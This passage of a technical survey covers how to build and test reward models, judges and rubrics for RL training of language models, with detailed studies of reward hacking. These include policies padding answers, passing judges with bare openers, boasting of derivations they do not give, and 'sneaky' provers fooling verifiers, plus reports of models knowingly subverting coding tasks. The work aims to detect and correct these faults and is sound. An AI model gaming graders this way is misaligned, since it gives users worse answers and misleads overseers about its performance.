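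Proximal Policy Exploration has two parts. The first encourages the policy to explore behaviour that is close to what it already does but rare in the buffer. The second chooses comparisons from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour, so that the reward model learns about new regions without becoming less accurate in old ones. Zhu and colleagues report that it used both human feedback and training experience more efficiently than the baselines.

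They did not test it on language models, but a builder could get a similar effect by applying best-of-16 sampling to the current policy and labelling some of the winners. A fault that the grader strongly overrates and that appears in 1% of current outputs would appear in about 15% of those winners. The builder would then have labels for the fault before it became common in training.

### Reweighting the labels already collected

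When new labels are too expensive, a builder can reweight the old ones. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, gives each pair this weight:

w = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) × π₀(rejected)].

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that generated the responses. In theory, with enough data, training with the weighted loss gives the best reward model for the current policy's outputs that the architecture allows.

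In the running example, about 20 of the 10,000 original pairs contain a padded answer. If the policy now pads 96% of its outputs, those 20 pairs carry about 98% of the total weight, so the reward model in effect learns from only 20 comparisons, which is too few. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in most of their language experiments. In the example, that power would reduce the weight of a pair with one padded answer from 22,000 times that of an ordinary pair to only 1% more, so the weights would hardly correct for the change in the policy.

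The measured gains were nevertheless large. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after three stages. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and final evaluation, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

At each stage, however, the researchers also measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one, and this change produced much of the improvement. In a single-seed test, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new KL reference alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no change to the reward model. Weakening the original penalty did not match the full method.

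### Graders that change during training

Some recent systems update the grader every few training steps and let models supply most of the supervision. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole scoring procedure, which can combine quality scores, checklists and penalties for particular flaws. Every five steps, an AI agent examines recent outputs and their scores, looks for a weakness in the scoring and proposes several revisions. The system re-scores the same outputs with the current and proposed versions, and adopts a revision only if it corrects the weakness without disturbing sound scores or removing useful distinctions between responses.

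A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model applied the criteria during training, and three other language models judged the final policies. The table compares EvoRS with RaR, which writes a fixed rubric for each query. The hacking rates count patterns that the researchers defined in advance and hid from the agent revising the grader.

| Training method | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Hacking, writing | Hacking, role-play |
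|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| RaR | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

Two further tests help explain the gain. When the agent could revise only the criteria, quality was 56.6 for writing and 61.2 for role-play. When the researchers used EvoRS's final grader throughout training, quality was 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play. A scoring procedure suited to late outputs may not suit early ones, consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that different policies learn best from different reward models. The evidence is weaker for writing, where EvoRS beat RaR by only half a point.

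*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a model to write yes-or-no criteria for each set of responses from the current policy. A second, fixed model applies the criteria. One part of the training reward favours criteria that some responses meet and others don't. A criterion met by a share v of the responses gets v(1 − v), so one met by four of eight responses gets 0.25, one met by seven gets 0.11 and one met by all eight gets 0.

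This reward doesn't measure whether the distinctions are good, since reversing every yes and no leaves it unchanged. A criterion that checks only whether an answer has references could earn the maximum reward. The method therefore also applies each set of criteria to a separate list of responses whose ranking is known, and rewards criteria that reproduce that ranking. The criteria-writing model is never shown this list, so it can't tailor the criteria to those responses. But if the ranked lists contain no padded answers, they protect little against padding.

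With 8-billion-parameter models, DynamicRubric trained better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. In later rounds, updated graders also gave better supervision than old ones. Tencent has deployed a model trained this way in WeChat Search, after live tests showed significant increases in search volume and time spent. A policy might increase both without giving more accurate answers.

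*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies video generation with a reward model that takes the generator's internal representation as input. The policy can exploit this reward model very quickly. When the reward model was fixed, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. CORE updates the reward model's scoring layer ten times for every generator update. Some of its training pairs compare a preferred real video with a newly generated one. Others compare preferred and less preferred real videos, because otherwise the reward model could succeed just by recognising generated footage.

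Updating the reward model frequently was not enough on its own. In earlier versions that also updated it, the motion score first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the videos became almost static. CORE also changed the generator's objective so that it stops pushing for a higher score once a generated video matches a real one for the same prompt, and keeps the two videos' internal features close. The generator's overall score on the VBench benchmark rose from 84.0 before training to 84.9. The size of the gain in motion is less certain, since the main text reports a score of 86.7 at step 600, while the two corresponding runs in the appendix scored 81.9 and 84.7.

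### Timing, size and starting point

A saturated reward is one reason to begin a new round. *DRACO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on long tasks, reports that rewards from fixed rubrics reached roughly 95% within about 25 steps and stayed there, so they barely distinguished between outputs. In *RARE* (2026), researchers trained two copies of the same policy for 20 more steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. The copy trained with the revised rubric then scored higher in all three styles of video production they tested.

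A grader can still score responses differently but prefer the wrong ones. Checking for saturation won't catch this, and the reward curve will look healthy, so the builder needs people to check outputs regularly. Reading 150 fresh outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of outputs. The checks should begin early, while sound answers are still common enough to pair with faulty ones.

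Changing the grader too often also has drawbacks. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains the policy and the rubric together, needs about 80 judge calls for 32 responses, while the methods it is tested against need 32 to 40. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs its rubric-updating model to change little or nothing while the policy is learning well, because drastic changes could destabilise it. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps its rubric fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, it gives more weight to the criteria that the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous wording, but preserves the core meaning.

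A round of new data can be small. If a dataset's first 10,000 pairs contained 20 padded answers, adding 1,000 pairs drawn from best-of-256 outputs would add about 450 more. The padded share of answers would rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, and the largest φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, the coverage measure for features, would fall from 1,000 to 47. A builder with a fixed budget could reasonably save half of it for three or four later rounds, though no experiment described here shows which split is best.

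Old data are worth keeping because they contain ordinary responses and examples of faults from earlier rounds, which could return if the grader no longer learned to penalise them. The performance of Pathmanathan and Huang's grader fell almost to chance when they fine-tuned it only on new pairs. If training on all the data takes too much compute, a sample from every round is a reasonable substitute. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this did slightly better than using the newest data alone.

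Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting from the reference policy, whereas Ackermann and colleagues continued from the current policy and did well. But Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05, 500 times as large as Wolf's, and only two or three stages in their main comparison, so training may have ended before their policies were seriously damaged. A builder can continue from the current policy while human checks show it is still improving, but should return to an earlier checkpoint or the reference policy once quality has fallen.

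### Shared errors in a closed loop

Updating a grader helps only if the new supervision is right where the old grader was wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, hypothesizes that graders and policies that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues can't test this because a gold model outside the loop supplied correct labels in every round.

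The danger is greatest when one model fills several roles. *EvoRubric* (2026), for example, uses the same model to generate responses and criteria. It needs no external model, although it can also use human expertise. If the model favors answers with more references, it may write padded answers and criteria that reward them, and further rounds would repeat the mistake in new labels. DynamicRubric's ranked lists reduce this risk, but they can become outdated as the policy develops faults that the lists don't contain.

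Even a small number of independent labels can break the agreement, because optimisation makes faults more common. A random sample of 200 reference outputs would contain 0.2 padded answers on average, but 200 best-of-256 outputs would contain about 45. Anyone who recognised padding as a fault would see the pattern at once in the best-of-256 outputs.

Training a grader partly on data from outside the loop doesn't guarantee stability, however. The versions of CORE that collapsed also trained their reward models on real videos from an existing set of preference pairs. According to the researchers, these versions differed from the successful one only in the generator's objective, so the strength and form of optimisation still matter.

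### Faults that survive repeated correction

Each round removes the faults that somebody notices. UK AISI notes that the evaluation organisation METR and others have shown recent models knowingly subverting users' intentions in coding tasks. It says developers respond by fixing the environments the models exploited, which probably leaves the harder-to-catch hacks untouched. It lists as an open question whether models will develop increasingly complex hacks.

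Repeated rounds of correction could leave a grader with mostly subtle faults. Suppose a grader rewards 80 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and each round of review finds and corrects 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the subtle ones. After three rounds, the total has fallen by 85%, leaving fewer than one obvious fault and about 15 subtle ones. A fourth round would find only one or two faults, which might make the grader seem almost free of them.

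The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and that the policy doesn't adapt when some are corrected. In practice, optimisation could make the remaining faults more common once the easier ones stop earning reward, just as correcting padding raised the second fault from 1% of outputs to 18%. Reviewers would then have more examples to inspect, but that wouldn't help if each one looked sound. UK AISI suggests studying this process with statistical analysis of Goodhart's law and with deliberately flawed benchmarks.

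A builder can apply the second idea on a small scale by planting known faults among the outputs that reviewers see. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 obvious planted faults but only 2 of 20 subtle ones, and they also find three subtle faults that were not planted, this suggests that the sample contains about 30 unplanted subtle faults. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to notice as the ones the policy produces.

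## Data for language-model judges, rubrics and verifiers

A reward model returns only a number, so someone who finds an overrated output has to guess which feature caused the high score. Judges, rubrics and verifiers give a builder more to inspect. A judge may write a critique, a rubric yields a verdict on each criterion, and a process verifier marks each step of a solution. The training data can be equally detailed, with critiques, graded examples, criteria or step labels. When a judge uses a rubric, a bad response may score well because the judge misread it, because the rubric omits what is wrong with it, or both. Training the judge on better examples will not add a missing criterion to the rubric.

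### Wrong answers that look right

Training a verifier for mathematics requires incorrect solutions. The most useful ones are those that the current verifier marks as correct, because solutions it already rejects barely change it. The same is true of preference pairs that a reward model already separates widely.

OpenAI researchers applied this idea to step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They mainly sent labellers solutions that their process verifier scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution must contain a mistake, and the verifier has probably missed it. The researchers collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, and retrained the verifier several times during collection so that later batches would target its remaining mistakes.

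"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested the benefit of choosing which solutions to label in a smaller experiment, with a large verifier in place of human labellers. A small verifier ranked 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The paper estimates that uniform selection would need 2.6 times as many labelled solutions to match this result. Without the 20%, the verifier being trained would see only convincing wrong answers and could learn to give convincing solutions low scores.

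This method finds only mistakes that the policy already makes. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, trained models to produce new ones. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Provers earned reward when the verifier accepted their solutions, which had to be correct for "helpful" provers and incorrect for "sneaky" ones. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions but worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions. The labels came from known final answers. In a field without such answers, a quick human reading would be a poor way to label convincing but incorrect solutions.

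### Answers with no content

Some judges accept answers that contain no argument. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied language models that compare an answer with a reference answer and output yes or no. The models often accepted a lone colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy produced only such short openers.

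To correct this, they added 20,000 negative examples to the 160,000 examples they already had, so the new ones made up one in nine of the total. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 training questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. A judge trained on the mixture almost never accepted the empty answers. Many correct solutions begin with the same openers, so examples made only of complete solutions do little to teach a judge that an opener by itself is worthless.

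Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a longer version of this failure in rubric-based training. It appeared in a baseline that first imitated a teacher model's complete answers and then trained on rubric scores from a Qwen3-32B judge. The teacher could see the rubric and was instructed to maximise the rubric score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, many of the baseline's responses included a claim to contain a full, factual derivation but no actual derivation. The paper's own method instead starts with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the teacher guides the policy token by token.

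The researchers regraded a batch of 4,096 of these training responses:

1. The original mean score was 0.830.
2. Phrase matching flagged 3,082 responses (75%) that made claims about their own correctness or compliance with the rubric.
3. The same judge regraded only the flagged responses. New instructions told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The mean for the whole batch fell to 0.422.
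4. A check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. The mean fell to 0.404.

Because the other scores stayed the same, the flagged responses must have lost an average of 0.54 points in the third step. The judge could evidently recognise the fault once its instructions described it. With the distillation method, phrase matching flagged only 1.7% of responses, and the mean fell from 0.894 to 0.889. That is too few regraded responses to tell how much the stricter instructions would lower the scores of ordinary answers.

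The fall to 0.42 also applies to one late batch, not to the baseline in general. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every held-out response with similar precautions, and the 7-billion-parameter baseline scored 0.815 on the science questions, compared with 0.829 for the distillation method.

When the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score, the baseline learned a different trick, which was to write outlines. One response about computer storage received full credit even though it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and gave none. Regrading cut the mean score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362.

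A builder can turn regraded responses into training examples for the judge, with a corrected verdict on each criterion. The set should include boasts, outlines, and some good answers that contain a boast, so that the judge doesn't learn to penalize every answer that contains one.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that compares two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only correct verdicts will also reinforce some bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Among correct verdicts, the judge's critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct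 and chose the better-structured one. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors, so rewarding the judge's verdict would teach it to value structure despite missing the errors.

To fix this, they use the human critiques as training data. A wrong verdict gets 0 points and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human's. Having the human critique makes the model's critique much easier to grade. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5 mini assessed critiques correctly 49% of the time when asked directly, and 86% when it compared their main points with those of the human critique.

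Most preference datasets have no written critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. They update it throughout training:

1. The judge writes critiques for some pairs that have human critiques and some that don't.
2. An external model scores the first group against the human critiques.
3. MetaRM trains on those scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the second group, again giving a bonus only when the verdict is correct.
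5. The judge trains on both groups.

MetaRM learns from the judge's current critiques before it scores any others. This requires no new human critiques, because the existing ones serve as a fixed standard for labelling the judge's new output. A version trained only at the start began with similar accuracy but became less accurate as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, without MetaRM, worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

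With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward. (The paper reports 64.8%, which doesn't match its own benchmark scores.) The difference was larger when the judges were used to select outputs. A policy solved 77.1% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ without selection. Picking the best of eight attempts with the verdict-only judge lowered this to 75.0%, while the critique-trained judge raised it to 86.0%. Each training step took 26% longer. The judge also still inherits the human critics' oversights.

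### Separating judge errors from rubric errors

When a judge applies a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Two studies from 2026 examined how policies exploit this reward, and only one was designed to separate the judge's errors from the rubric's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In a separate test, judges without the rubric compared the trained policy with the original, rating each on a seven-point scale.

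| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel | New credits the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

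The level of rejected credits is hard to interpret, because a judge whose verdicts on a criterion vary at random will repeatedly give new credit for it. The rise in rejected credits under the weak judge is clearer evidence of exploitation, and it also appeared in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

Using the strong judge removed 58% of the quality decline in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining 42% and 19% are rough upper limits on how much of the decline the rubric caused, since the strong judge also made mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so these percentages could change if the training were repeated.

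The judges made three kinds of mistakes: they credited criteria that a response met only in part (36%), treated implied content as stated (35%), or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. The most common single mistake was to accept one half of a two-part criterion. The judges' instructions already required every part, so another reminder in the prompt is unlikely to help much. A builder could split two-part criteria, or train the judge on responses that satisfy one part and fail the other.

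The rubrics themselves were flawed because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to verified correctness or to things a response should avoid. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's responses had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

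A second rubric may not reveal this kind of fault. The same policy's score on HealthBench kept rising until the end of training, but inclusion also accounts for 76% of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics.

The other study, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), planted known biases in the judge. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second copy added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. When the bonus rewarded self-praise, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised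 it to 47.4. This shows that a biased judge can be enough to make a policy worse. Because the researchers planted the fault in the judge, the experiment doesn't measure how much the rubric contributes to reward hacking.

The experiment suggests which biases to correct first. On the instruction-following dataset, the policy began exploiting favoured words at step 116, format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a response contained the feature were 1.09 times as high among good responses as among poor ones for favoured words, 0.86 times for format and 0.53 times for self-praise. If good answers tend to have a feature, ordinary training towards good answers makes it more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. A builder can calculate these ratios from early outputs and start with the features that have the highest ratios, adding good answers without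 the feature and poor answers with it. This pattern comes from only six runs.

To find out which kind of data to collect, a builder can regrade a few hundred high-scoring outputs with a stronger judge and the same rubric. If the scores fall sharply, the training judge needs better examples. If the scores stay high but careful readers who haven't seen the rubric dislike the outputs, the criteria need rewriting.

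### Rewriting rubrics with adversarial answers

EvoRS and DynamicRubric revise criteria while the policy trains. RubricArmor, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repairs them beforehand, using answers written to exploit the rubric:

1. A language model drafts a rubric for the prompt.
2. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
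3. A verifier checks that the response gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The verifier checks that the response now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds. In one example, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia.

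The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses with a known winner. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1% with rubrics drafted directly, 74.0% with the iterative refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad. The gain therefore depends on having a concrete bad response to repair the rubric against. Longer rubrics don't explain it, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests.

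Training on these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best rubrics. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not track true quality against rubric score during training.

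RubricArmor corrects only the defects in the grader's data that its quality judge recognises. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the verifier's, so any kind of defect that it misses could survive every round, as with EvoRubric.

### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics written by models. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a small set of documents and presses for a conclusion they can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the documents don't support it. A hidden certificate lists the claims an answer may and may not make. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, and an attacker then writes an answer to exploit that rubric. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer and a third model, the oracle, finds that the attacker's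 answer violates the certificate.

One task required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but its documents reported no prevention trials. The generated rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero, so an answer of 0.0% scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them. Rubrics written to follow the certificates failed on none of the 45, but this comparison favours them because the oracle relied on the same certificates. For the best model, Claude Opus 5, adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the 45 tasks from 36% to 22%.

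The rates also depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the oracle. The measured failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder can use the benchmark to compare rubric writers under one fixed oracle, but shouldn't treat any single rate as the true one.

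The benchmark becomes a source of data only if the builder rewrites the rubrics that fail and attacks them again. Generating several rubrics for each prompt may also help. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that survived. Rewritten rubrics could go too far and reward refusal on every task, so the benchmark also includes 48 answerable tasks, many of which look like traps.

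### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. The rubric and the judge stay the same. This is meant to stop a trick that exploits one criterion from earning reward at every step.

Suppose one response leads the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped with 50% probability, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for responses that depend on one criterion, without changing which response has the larger average lead. A policy that gains from padding under one criterion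 and loses nothing under the rest is still rewarded on average for padding.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard, on benchmarks separate from the training prompts. The table shows gold scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
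| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing half the criteria raised the late score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Removing 60% in medicine left the score 0.5 points below ordinary training. Smaller policies gained between zero and 5.3 points, and which of the two rates worked better varied. Dropping similar criteria together worked even better. If three criteria repeat one requirement, removing each independently with 50% probability eliminates all three only 12.5% of the time, while removing them as a block does so half the time.

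These gains come from a slower decline in the gold score. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that dropout does more than delay the decline, because over two passes through the data it generally kept gold scores higher at the same rate of wrongly credited criteria. However, they ran each condition only once. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would also have given a gold score of 67.5, ten points above the late-training average with dropout.

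Finding that peak normally requires regular grading by a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token in this experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it in the prompt. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

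## Testing whether the data were good enough

Optimising a model against a grader raises the grader's score whether or not the model's outputs improve, so a rising score can't show that the training data were adequate. Other tests can reveal faults, but the more informative ones take more work. A builder can start with the tests that take the least work and go back to the data as soon as one fails.

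### Held-out pairs and unfamiliar models

The easiest test is accuracy on pairs withheld from training. Low accuracy means something basic is wrong, such as reversed labels or too little data, but a high score shows only that the grader can handle responses like those it learned from. The builder should split the data by prompt, since two pairs for the same prompt often share a response.

Accuracy would be enough if random noise were the grader's only fault. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relationship for normally distributed quality and noise. Their equations simplify to

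real share of the apparent gain = sin²[π × (accuracy − 0.5)].

At 75% accuracy, half of any rise in the grader's score would be real. The share would be about a fifth at 65% accuracy and four-fifths at 85%. Actual graders didn't all follow this curve in best-of-n tests. As n grew, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every grader with another, even though some graders in the two tests had similar accuracy.

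Calibration is how well a grader's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a standard measure of calibration error had almost no correlation with the quality of the optimised policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does recommend calibration checks, alongside human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

The next test measures the grader's accuracy on pairs written by models absent from the training data. Suppose a grader gets 75% of 1,000 familiar pairs right but only 66% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The sampling error on the difference is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point drop, and the grader may have learned particular models' styles. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the optimised policy is also an unfamiliar model and its outputs may be much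 stranger than those in the test.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

A public benchmark also saves the work of collecting and labelling pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and ties. About 70% are previously unused questions from real users. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A grader does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

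*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that combines 16,038 votes from Arena visitors with 2,555 prompts. Each prompt has 32 responses that a program can check for correctness.

Five research groups have compared benchmark accuracy with results after optimisation:

- Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven test sets, and used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning.
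- Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Arena visitors on the results.
- Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each in turn served as the gold model for the other nine.
- Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against each of 13 reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard.
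- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against several language-model judges and averaged its results on eight benchmarks.

The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with the results. Pearson correlations measure how well the points fit a straight line, and Spearman correlations compare rankings.

| Experiment | Optimiser | Correlation with accuracy |
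|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Rough signal, only among weak graders |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |
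| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. The 0.87 partly reflects the wide range of reward models, since it is easier to tell a poor grader from a good one than to rank several good ones. The 0.77 is much less certain, because it comes from only nine policies (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95) and the researchers tried many measures. The best policy would win about 55% of votes against the model it started from, and four of the nine scored slightly below that model. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

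The evidence is less encouraging for reinforcement learning, particularly in newer studies. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy because they had a different base model or different training prompts from the policy. The researchers recommend copying a leading reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

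Shang and colleagues explain part of the problem. Reinforcement learning generally makes an output more common only if its score is above the policy's current average. If that average is 1.0, a grader that scores a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.6 has ranked them wrongly, but training discourages both. Some errors even help training. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a more common one 0.8 and everything else −1. With correct scores, the policy first settled on the common output and stalled. When the researchers scored that output −1 instead, the policy went straight to the best one. They therefore tested a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses scored below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

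Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of judges with similar scores producing different outcomes. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily with both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. Counting a verdict only when its reasons were also sound raised the correlation with policy quality to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, that comparison covers only about seven judges, and their accuracy is so similar that any correlation between accuracy and policy quality would be hard to detect. Another limitation is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons, assessed the judges against them and supplied training data for two of the judges.

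More specialised benchmarks give mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n rankings and 0.37 with reinforcement learning rankings, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other personalisation benchmarks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) claims a strong correlation for its benchmark, which tests six dimensions of preference separately.

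A low benchmark score is therefore a good reason to reject a grader, but a high one is a poor reason to choose it for reinforcement learning. Builders can make their own test sets more predictive in three ways:

- **Match the prompts.** Rewriting the test prompts weakened the correlation for reinforcement learning in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.
- **Choose pairs at the right level.** Pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, pairs of a strong and a middling response were better. Which model wrote the responses mattered less.
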